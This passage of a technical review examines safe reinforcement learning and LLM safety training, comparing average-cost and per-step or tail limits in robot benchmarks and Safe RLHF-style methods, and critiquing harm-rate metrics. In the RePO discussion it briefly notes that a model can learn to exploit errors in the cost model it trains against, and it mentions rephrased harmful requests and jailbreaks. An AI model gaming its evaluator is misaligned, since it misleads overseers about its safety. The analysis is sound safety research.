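ξ = ½ × (1 − m² / v)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the excesses in the sample. This is always below 1/2, whatever the data. The fitted tail therefore always has a finite variance and a finite CVaR, even if the true α is 1 and both are infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state that the estimator requires ξ below 1/2, and their controlled test used 0.4.

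In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce EVO, an algorithm that fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed their average. EVO adds a quantile of this distribution to the average cost and requires the sum to stay within the budget, which leaves a safety margin that grows as the tail gets heavier. However, the theory supports the generalised Pareto shape only above a high threshold, and EVO starts the tail at the average cost. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal values are close together.

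They report that EVO maintained zero constraint violations in several simulated tasks after reaching the permitted region. Their evidence is a set of curves showing that average cost stayed below the limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming's example policy would also stay below 25 on such a curve, even though it has a cost of 100 in one episode in ten.

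## What experiments in simulated control tasks show

Defenders and critics of average budgets disagree about whether policies trained under an average budget keep breaking per-step limits, and about how much a stricter limit reduces reward. Experiments can test both points, and most of the evidence comes from simulated robots in one family of benchmarks.

### How the benchmarks work

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, followed in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for approaching a goal and gets a new goal each time it reaches one. The floor contains *hazards*, circles that the robot can drive through but shouldn't, and sometimes solid obstacles such as pillars. The robots range from Point, a simple body that slides along the ground, to machines with legs. In the velocity tasks, the robot earns reward by moving forward but has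 to stay under a speed limit.

The cost is usually 1 at each step with a violation and 0 otherwise, though some navigation tasks add up several kinds of violation. As Tetteh and Fleming explain, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget of 25 applies to its total cost. The robot is therefore allowed to be in violation on 2.5% of its steps, on average. The highest step cost is 1 whether the robot clips a hazard once or sits in it for 500 steps, so it is not very informative here. The share of episodes with any violation is more useful, but most papers report only the mean episode cost.

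Papers often report a spread with this mean, but it is usually the spread between training runs (*seeds*), not between episodes. Suppose a paper trains five seeds and tests each for 50 episodes. Policy A would have a mean cost of exactly 1. Policy B has the same true mean, but there is a 78% chance that none of the 250 test episodes includes its rare accident. In that case, the paper would report a cost of 0.0 ± 0.0 for B, which would make it look safer than A.

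*SteinGate* (2026) also reports the share of episodes within the cost limit during the last fifth of training. This measure makes it easy to spot a policy that exceeds the limit in one episode out of ten. Policy B is harder to spot because it would score 99.9%, compared with 100% for policy A.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium is designed around expected total cost, so it tests methods with per-step limits on a criterion they don't optimise. Even so, one of the paper's two per-step methods had the best overall trade-off between reward and violations across eight tasks, in a comparison that included CPO.

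### Violations under an average budget

An expected-cost budget of 25 allows violations of a per-step limit in every episode, and it doesn't determine whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five expected-cost algorithms on PointGoal1, in which the Point robot must reach goals among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the results over three or four training runs. The last column below follows from their figures and would be 10% if every episode had the same cost.

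| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes | Share of all cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

Only CPO met the budget of 25. Its worst 10 episodes in 100 accounted for nearly three quarters of its total cost, while the other 90 averaged less than 6. This is the pattern critics of averages warn about, although CPO also earned very little reward.

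The other four algorithms are weaker evidence for the critics because their mean costs were about twice the budget, so the mean alone was enough to reject them. The same is true of the results on two harder tasks, where mean costs were between 51 and 87 and the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 246 and 455. Training failed to satisfy the average constraint in these cases, so the results are not evidence against averaging itself.

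### Setting the budget to zero

An average limit and a hard limit are equivalent if the budget is zero, so a zero budget is a fairer test of whether expected-cost methods can prevent violations. Zhao and colleagues ran this test in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023). Their algorithm, SCPO, includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only increases in it. If the costs in an episode are 2, 1, 5 and 3, it counts 2, 0, 3 and 0, which sum to the highest cost, 5. Writing the maximum as a sum lets SCPO limit its expected value in much the same way as CPO limits expected total cost.

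They compared SCPO with eight other methods on 14 tasks in an extended version of Safety Gym, with two seeds per task. Every method with a constraint had a cost limit of zero. Two of the tasks gave these results:

| Method | Ant, 8 hazards: reward | Ant, 8 hazards: mean cost | Point, 8 pillars: reward | Point, 8 pillars: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 2.62 | 0.187 | 2.61 | 3.48 |
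| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.63 | 0.167 | 2.62 | 0.66 |
| CPO | 2.61 | 0.133 | 2.64 | 0.57 |
| SCPO | 2.59 | 0.033 | 2.42 | 0.26 |

In the hazard tasks, the cost of a step is the robot's depth inside the circle. In the pillar tasks, it is 1 while the robot touches a pillar.

SCPO had the lowest mean cost in 12 of the 14 tasks, and a safety layer did better in the other two, both drone tasks. Like the expected-cost methods, SCPO kept violating a limit of zero. SCPO's mean cost of 0.26 in the pillar task could come from one step of contact in about a quarter of the episodes, or from 260 steps of contact in one episode out of 1,000.

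The constraints are equivalent when the limit is zero, so SCPO's advantage must come from how the algorithm learns rather than from a stricter requirement. One part of its method corrects for unbalanced training data. Once an episode has passed its highest cost, there are no further increases to predict, so most of the examples are zeros, and SCPO discards the surplus. Without this step, it earned less reward and had higher costs in a drone task.

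Zhao and colleagues also tracked the highest step cost in each episode for the Point robot with eight hazards. The average across episodes was between 0.01 and 0.05 during training, so the typical worst violation was shallow. With a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods, because it took long detours and its episodes lasted longer.

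SCPO limits only the expected value of the highest cost. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, acknowledge that violations may therefore remain fairly common if their distribution has a long tail. Their successor algorithm, ASCPO, limits the mean of the highest cost plus k times its variance. The theory says that the highest cost then stays within the limit with probability at least

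1 − 1 / (k²v + 1)

where v is the smallest variance that any policy can have. With v = 0.01, setting k to 10 guarantees only 50%, and reaching 99% requires a k of about 100. If some policy has no variance at all, the guarantee is empty.

The working version of ASCPO also replaces some maximums in the theory with averages and treats other terms as tunable settings, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The paper reports that ASCPO handled constraints much better than earlier methods on 19 tasks with seven kinds of robot, again with a cost limit of zero. Its main measures are reward, mean episode cost and mean cost per step, none of which measures the probability that the guarantee covers.

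### A per-step limit through reachability

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, choose a per-step limit over average budgets. Their algorithm, SSM, learns a reachability value, which estimates the worst violation ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. In states that this estimate classifies as safe, SSM looks for reward among actions that keep the robot safe. In other states, it tries to reduce the worst violation.

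The policy is a *diffusion* model, which turns random noise into an action over five steps. It can learn to pass an obstacle on either side. The more common Gaussian policy centres its actions on a single value, which may lie between the two safe options and lead into the obstacle.

Li and colleagues tested SSM on two velocity tasks, HalfCheetah (a running robot) and Swimmer. They ran each method with five seeds and 50 test episodes per seed.

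| Method | Kind of limit | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: mean cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | average | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | average | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | per step | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| RESPO | per step | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| SSM | per step | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |

SSM's result on HalfCheetah is impressive, since a mean cost that rounds to 0.0 implies fewer than 13 unsafe steps in roughly 250,000. CAL and ALGD both exceeded the budget of 25 there at the end of training, but both were within it after 25%, 50% and 75% of training. Their final costs were also noisy, with standard errors of about 6 for CAL and 18 for ALGD. Both methods seem to stay near the budget, as one would expect of algorithms that trade permitted violations for reward.

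Setting a per-step limit does not ensure that training will enforce it. RAC also aims for a per-step limit but had by far the highest cost. In two of its five seeds, the learned penalty weight fell to about zero and the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step.

Another experiment in the same paper is more favourable to expected-cost methods. In CarGoal1, a car must reach goals among hazards. With an average cost budget of zero, a Lagrangian method with a Gaussian policy had a reward of 29.0 and a mean cost of 5.67. Switching to a diffusion policy, still with an average budget, raised the reward to 36.3 and cut the cost to 1.27. SSM, with a diffusion policy and a per-step limit, had a reward of 36.1 and a cost of 1.00. Most of the improvement came from the diffusion policy, and the type of limit made little difference.

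SSM's mean cost of 1.00 came from 6.5% of the test episodes, which had an average cost of about 15. Li and colleagues don't report the share of episodes that incurred a cost under the expected-cost methods. Comparing that share would be most useful, because two policies with nearly the same mean cost could differ a lot in how often they fail.

The experiments also compared methods on two quadrotors and an F-16, all simulated. Each method had to predict which starting states were safe for its own policy, and a test flight then checked the prediction. In every task, CAL wrongly accepted more unsafe states than any other method. The comparison partly measures how well a method can predict danger, which is a different skill from avoiding it.

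SSM's safety depends on predictions from a neural network. If the designer knew that the network's error was at most ε, requiring a safety margin of ε would prevent SSM from classifying an unsafe state as safe. Li and colleagues say that such a bound is hard to obtain, and their experiments use no margin. Their theory also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

### How much reward a stricter limit costs

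In the SCPO experiments, stricter safety reduced reward only slightly. SCPO's reward was about 1% below that of unconstrained TRPO for the four-legged Ant robot and 7% below for the Point robot among eight pillars. The reward function helps explain why the loss was small. At each step, the robot earns the distance it has moved closer to the goal, plus a bonus of 1 on arrival, which ends the episode. These distances add up to the same total for any route between the same two points, so a detour around a hazard reduces the reward very little.

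Strict limits also reduce reward only slightly in the velocity tasks. A budget of 25 lets the robot break the speed limit on only 2.5% of its steps, which can't add much to the distance it covers. On HalfCheetah, SSM earned 2% more reward than ALGD and 5% more than CAL, but on Swimmer it earned 8% less than ALGD.

Changing one algorithm's settings gives a cleaner estimate of how much reward is lost by reducing violations, because everything else stays the same. In CarGoal1, Li and colleagues reduced the weight that SSM places on reward to a quarter of its default. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 6.5% to 3.3%, and reward fell by 2%.

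With one of the quadrotors, the researchers varied how many actions the algorithm compares to check whether a state is safe. With the default of eight, 11 of 500 test flights included a violation. With 32, none did, but the quadrotor ended its flights 41% further from the target state on average. Other settings followed this pattern less clearly, and the researchers tried 12 variants on the same 500 starting states, so the absence of violations may be partly luck.

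Tetteh and Fleming found a much higher price in PointGoal1. They tried to bring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes down to 25 with four kinds of method:

- a learned estimate of which states are safe, which decides when the robot may pursue reward
- the remaining budget as part of the state
- a penalty weight that responds to the costliest recent episodes
- a learned prediction of the worst costs that could follow each action

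All four failed. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. In PointButton1, that average stayed between 200 and 420.

The trade-off between reward and safety can't explain this result. A robot that stands still outside the hazards earns no reward and incurs no cost, so a useless policy can still be safe. The methods produced policies that were neither useful nor safe, which suggests that training failed. Tetteh and Fleming say their results don't isolate the cause, but suggest that the hazards may occupy places the robot needs to cross.

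Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion results were very different. On the two tasks where the baseline's worst episodes had the highest costs, several methods brought the tail within budget without a collapse in reward. One of them was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower average budget, which supports defenders of expected-cost limits, who say that many failures come from a badly chosen budget. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a running robot can often be safe and earn a high reward in the same episode, whereas their navigation policies rarely did both.

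The reward lost to strict limits may also depend on whether the map changes between episodes. The car in CarGoal1 had the same map in every episode and could memorize a safe route, while the Point robot in Tetteh and Fleming's tests had a new map every time. Reward losses measured on a fixed map may therefore underestimate the losses on maps the robot hasn't seen before.

### Failures that these tests would miss

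These benchmarks contain almost no severe failures. If only one kind of violation counts, a 1,000-step episode can have a total cost of at most 1,000, or 40 times the usual budget. The robot can also drive out of a hazard undamaged and carry on. The benchmarks can't produce an accident with a cost a million times the budget, where the choice between an average and a hard limit matters most.

Very rare failures probably wouldn't appear in these experiments either. *SteinGate* trains each method for 10 million steps on each of six seeds, or 60,000 episodes in total if each lasts 1,000 steps. A failure that occurs in one in a million episodes would have about a 6% chance of appearing during that training. The 500 quadrotor flights without a violation are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% per flight.

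Using few seeds can also hide training failures. If RAC fails on 40% of seeds, as it did on HalfCheetah, a study with two seeds, the number used in the SCPO study, would have a 36% chance of including no failures. Zhao and colleagues warn that SCPO policies can still break their limits in deployment, and strongly recommend adding a separate safety monitor in safety-critical applications.

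## Language models trained under a limit on average harm

A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for the robot, the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action and the finished response is an episode. Most training methods score only the finished response, so a limit on each step and a limit on the total are largely the same. Harm is still averaged over prompts and over the different responses the model might give to the same prompt.

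### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps the language model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

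A single preference score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. The researchers therefore had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one combined ranking.

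The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and the labels train a *cost model*. Of two responses to the same prompt, the more harmful one should have the higher cost C. The labels fix the zero point through

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 therefore means a 50% chance that the response is harmful, a cost of 5 means a 99.3% chance, and a negative cost means the response is probably harmless.

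Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as a hard limit, with C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. They then replace it with

E[C] ≤ −m

where m is a safety margin that the designer chooses. Their reason is practical. Guaranteeing safety for every possible response is "not straightforward using RL methods", while an average cost has the same form as the average reward, so the Lagrangian method can handle both.

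They started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had found by attacking the model. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Harm can therefore fall a lot during training under an average limit, although the new prompts probably contributed too. By the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly kept it that way. Once the average is within the limit, the constraint no longer pushes training to remove the remaining harmful responses.

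### How harmless responses offset harmful ones

Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so one response's negative cost can cancel another's positive cost. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and give an example with two prompts. The response to the first has a cost of −10 and the response to the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a budget of zero, but the second response is harmful.

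Under the formula for the labels, this trade can make one response slightly less likely to be harmful and another much more likely. If training lowers the cost of a refusal from −10 to −20, the probability that the refusal is harmful falls from 0.005% to practically zero. The average cost stays the same if another response goes from −5 to 5, but the probability that this response is harmful rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

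Dai and colleagues describe a safety margin as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but that probability also depends on how negative the costs of harmless responses are. Markov's inequality doesn't bound it, because costs can be negative. Suppose every harmless response has a cost of −20 and every harmful one has a cost of 5. If the average cost must be at most 0, up to 80% of responses can be harmful. A margin of 10 lowers the limit to −10, which still allows up to 40%.

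Peng and colleagues also tested this in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each harmful response reduced the number of such responses.

### Clipping the cost of each response

That second method is *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO). It replaces C with max(C, 0), which with a budget of zero is equivalent to a hard limit on every response. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

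E[R] − λ E[max(C, 0)]

where R is the reward. In the example with two prompts, the average clipped cost is 2.5, so the harmful response now counts against the model.

The working algorithm splits each batch of responses by cost. For responses with a cost C of zero or less, it optimizes only the reward R. For the others, it optimizes (R − λC) / (1 + λ), so cost has half the weight when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average clipped cost.

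Peng and colleagues trained two models on Safe RLHF's data and compared them with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. They used Safe RLHF's released cost model to compute costs both during training and for the table below. The last column gives the share of responses that OpenAI's GPT-4 judged safe.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Outputs within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 |
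|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

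Both Safe RLHF models easily keep their average cost within the limit of zero, yet 9% of outputs from one and 23% from the other exceed it. The average limit would also allow much worse outputs. With Alpaca-7B, the cost of every harmful output could rise by about 130 before the overall average reached zero.

RePO cut the share of outputs over the limit by more than half in both cases, but clipping may not explain all of this. RePO on Llama3.2-3B had almost the same average cost and share of outputs within the limit as Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. Much of RePO's advantage on Llama3.2-3B could therefore come from lower costs overall, which a stricter average budget might also have achieved. The Alpaca-7B results are better evidence for clipping, because the two methods had similar average costs but different shares of outputs over the limit. However, Peng and colleagues seem to have used an already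 released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca-7B, so other details of the training may have differed.

The stricter limit did not make the models less helpful, at least as measured by the reward model. RePO raised the average reward by 1.01 on Alpaca-7B and 0.16 on Llama3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20, respectively.

Far fewer responses were rated safe by GPT-4 than by the cost model. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompts, since most of those used with GPT-4 came from other datasets. But a model can also learn to exploit the errors of the cost model it trains against, and scoring it with the same cost model would not reveal this. With Alpaca-7B, SACPO ranked below Safe RLHF under the cost model but above it under GPT-4.

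RePO also provides no hard guarantee. Peng and colleagues cap λ because a penalty that grows too fast is hard to control. If the cap is 4, a harmful response with a cost of 2 loses 8 points, so training should still favor it if it adds 10 to the reward. A higher cap would rule out this response but not one with a cost of 0.1. About 4% of outputs in one case and 9% in the other remained over the limit.

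### Clipping after averaging

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty that looks similar:

E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0)

This method averages the costs before clipping, so costs of −10 and 5 with a budget of zero produce a penalty of zero, just as under the ordinary average limit. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only in expectation and argue that a worst-case limit on every response would make training brittle.

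Their cost model removes one source of cancellation because it outputs a number between 0 and 1, so Markov's inequality applies again. With a budget of 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher. However, a score near 1 means that a response is very likely to be harmful, and doesn't measure how severe the harm is.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the best policy for this objective. According to the theorem, that policy exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R_max / ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This condition on λ is slightly too weak when rewards can be negative. Breaking the limit could then raise the reward from −R_max to R_max, so λ would have to be twice as large. Pandit and colleagues instead choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max, so the theorem guarantees little about the models they trained.

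Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model also matters for the other methods. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five harm labels, so the comparisons can dominate training. A harmless response may then get a positive cost just because the others were even safer. The cost model also reacted to words such as "dangerous" in harmless responses. It classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model as safe, although human experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe.

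These prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own test set, which includes harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Dai and colleagues report an accuracy of about 86% on their own data. On 1,172 prompts, people judged the new method's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's about 59% of the time, with ties counting as half. The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

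### High confidence in an average

An estimated average can be within budget when the true average is not. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this problem with HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside, train on the rest with an extra safety margin, and test the trained model on the prompts they set aside. The test uses an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

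upper bound = sample mean + t × s / √n

Here n is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the confidence level. If the bound is within budget, the algorithm returns the new model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. At 90% confidence, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over budget.

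Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −10 in 99% of cases and 100 in the other 1%. In a typical test with 4,000 responses, the mean is −8.9, the standard deviation is about 11 and the upper bound is about −8.7. The model easily passes with a budget of zero, although about 40 of its test responses were very harmful. A larger test would estimate the average more precisely but would not make the harmful responses less likely.

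*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which balances reward against cost as the model generates text, describes HC-RLHF as replacing the expectation constraint with a high-confidence guarantee, but that guarantee is still about an expectation. The paper also states the Safe RLHF problem with a limit on the average.

The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. For example, if one response in 100,000 has a cost of 200,000 and the rest have a cost of −1, the true average is about 1, which is over a budget of zero. A test with 4,000 responses has a 96% chance of including only costs of −1, in which case the model passes. Cost models rarely give such extreme scores. If the scores have known limits, the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality. For 4,000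 costs between −50 and 50, it adds a margin of 1.7 at 90% confidence.

A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on rankings, without Safe RLHF's harm labels. Rankings determine only the differences in cost between responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the data equally well. The test can establish that the average cost is below zero, but zero has no fixed connection to harm.

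In 30 runs with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the algorithm never returned a model that was over budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the final test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

A second experiment compared budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

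### Checking the budget while the model writes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and control which responses it produces. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with InferenceGuard, which tracks the remaining cost budget as the model writes. InferenceGuard repeatedly samples several continuations and keeps the most promising ones. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict the final reward and whether the finished response will stay within budget. InferenceGuard gives a large penalty to continuations that are predicted to go over budget.

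Ji and colleagues extend Sootla and colleagues' almost-sure guarantee, which also relies on an infinite penalty, to language models. The extension requires every prompt to have at least one safe response, which is usually true because a model can refuse. The theorem limits a cost model's score, so a harmful response that the cost model scores as harmless still counts as safe.

The working algorithm tries a limited number of continuations, uses a finite penalty and relies on a network that can be wrong. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget of 10. With Beaver-7B-v3, the model from Safe RLHF's third round, all of them did. Training under an average limit and checking individual responses can therefore work well together.

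Ji and colleagues also tested several other search methods with a fixed penalty weight on cost. Some of these methods had a reasonable average cost, but none met the limit on individual responses. They were also too cautious with answers that were already safe, which lowered their reward. Peng and colleagues describe the same combination of excess caution and remaining harm.

The proof requires costs that are never negative. Ji and colleagues consider this natural, but the Safe RLHF cost model they use gives negative scores to harmless text. A developer has to clip these scores or convert them some other way, because otherwise a harmless opening could offset a harmful ending. Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

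### Limiting the worst human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit harm as people rate it, and control the CVaR of these ratings instead of their mean. Their method needs a set of prompts with several responses each, human ratings for all the responses, and an automatic scorer. It then chooses a cut-off for the automatic score:

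1. For each possible cut-off, keep only the responses that score below it.
2. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the responses that remain, or zero if none do.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which this bound, and the bound for every lower cut-off, is within the target.

When a user sends a new prompt, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off, or it declines to answer. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is inaccurate, because the cut-off comes from human ratings. However, with a poor scorer, the system has to sample more responses before it finds an acceptable one.

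Suppose harm ratings run from 0 to 1, and the average for the worst 10% of responses is limited to 0.25. Up to 2.5% of all responses, or one in 40, can still have the worst possible rating if the others are all harmless. A limit of 0.25 on the ordinary average would allow 25%, so the tail limit is ten times as strict in this case.

The main guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of rated prompts grows. It also assumes that ratings have a maximum and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the rated ones. Chen and colleagues compared their method with two versions with finite-sample guarantees, which also met the targets but were more cautious and needed more sampling.

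Chen and colleagues used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data as the automatic scorer. They used 60% of their 10,000 prompts to choose the cut-off and 40% to test it, and the measured CVaR stayed within the target. This supports the statistical method, but human raters might disagree with the scorer in ways that are harder for the method to handle. The smallest tail tested in the experiments was the worst 10%.

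### A dominance constraint that ignores the worst cases

Requiring first-order stochastic dominance over a reference model would be stricter than a single CVaR limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for this with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Their constraint is

∫ max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ, with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the VaR at level u and κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the improvements at levels where the new model has a lower cost. Levels where it has a higher cost count as zero, so they can't reduce the sum.

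Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 5, while 99% of the new model's responses have a cost of 0 and the other 1% have a cost of 100. The sum is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the new model satisfies the constraint for any κ up to 4.95.

| Measure | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5 | 1 |
| 90% CVaR | 5 | 10 |
| Highest cost | 5 | 100 |

The new model is better on average, but its worst responses have 20 times the cost. It does not dominate the reference, because it is more likely to exceed a cost of 5.

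Versions of RAD that give more weight to the worst outcomes can fail in the same way. For 90% CVaR, the worst tenth of outcomes gets a weight of 10, so the weighted improvement is 10 × 0.09 × 5 = 4.5. The new model therefore passes for any κ up to 4.5, even though its 90% CVaR has doubled. If all the costs were three times as high, it would also pass with κ = 10, the value that Chittepu and colleagues use in their experiments.

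Their theorems are consistent with this example. They prove that, for any choice of weights,

fall in risk = weighted improvements − weighted deteriorations

With the CVaR weights, this is 4.5 − 9.5 = −5, which is the rise from 5 to 10. Their main corollary guarantees a fall of at least κ only if there are no deteriorations. They acknowledge that the sum of improvements doesn't by itself certify dominance. They expect the deteriorations to approach zero as training converges, but don't prove this. Constraining the deteriorations to zero would enforce dominance directly.

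The training procedure discourages rare failures more than the constraint requires. Apart from some smoothing, a response gets a bonus for each level at which the new model beats the reference, if the response's own cost is no higher than the new model's cost at that level. In the example, a response with a cost of 0 gets the full bonus and one with a cost of 100 gets none, so training makes the costly response less likely. But a response with a cost of 10 gets no bonus either, so the procedure doesn't favor it over the response with a cost of 100.

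Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and with seven versions of RAD, using three random seeds for each. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five versions of RAD scored higher, with the CVaR version at 97%, three others at 96% and one at 94%. The version with equal weights (92%) and the VaR version (88%) scored lower, so the paper's statement that RAD is consistently safer is too strong.

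The CVaR version also had a clearly lower 90% CVaR than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost. The lower CVaR is better evidence than meeting the constraint would be, because the comparison subtracts deteriorations from improvements and would reveal the problem with the model in the example. It would still miss rarer failures. If the cost of 100 occurred in only 0.1% of cases, the new model's 90% CVaR would be 1, well below the reference model's 5.

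Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. It judged the version with power-law weights less harmful than Safe RLHF on 30.4% and more harmful on 20.7%. These percentages don't measure how much more harmful one response is than another, so a slightly rude answer and detailed instructions for a weapon could each count as one loss.

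## What a safety score averaged over prompts leaves out

Most published safety scores also count every harmful response equally. A developer might report that 99.9% of a model's test responses were safe, meaning that a judge, usually another language model, labelled the other 0.1% harmful. That 0.1% is the *harm rate*, which researchers call the *attack success rate* when the test prompts are attacks. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the attack success rate as the most widely used safety metric for language models, although researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

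### What goes into a harm rate

For N test prompts with one response each, the calculation is

harm rate = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N) / N

where Iᵢ is 1 if the judge considers response i harmful and 0 otherwise. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, uses this formula with GPT-4o as the judge. It sets I to 1 if the response fulfils the malicious request and 0 if the model refuses, so the judge has to put a partial answer in one group or the other.

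Sampling one response per prompt gives little information about how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Ten failures on 10,000 prompts could come from ten prompts that always produce a harmful response, or from a model that fails on each prompt once in 1,000 attempts. If users sent every prompt 100 times, ten prompts would produce a harmful response at least once in the first case, and about 950 would in the second.

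The formula also ignores severity. Suppose two models have these failures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 responses | 10 | 1 |
| Harm of each failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm per response | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no failure in 1,000 test responses | 37% | 90% |

Model B's harm rate is a tenth of model A's, but its expected harm is 100 times as high. A harm rate is an expected cost only if every failure has the same cost.

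Grading severity would not be enough to fix a 1,000-prompt test, because model B would have no failures to grade in nine out of ten such tests.

### The choice of prompts

Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 difficult prompts, so its score is 95%. If the developer adds 9,000 requests for recipes and the model answers them all safely, the score rises to 99.5%, even though the model still fails on the same 50 prompts.

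Harder prompts have the opposite effect. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 99.78% on requests that violate the rules of its developer, Anthropic, and calls the test saturated. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 94.67%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the failure rate rose by a factor of 24.

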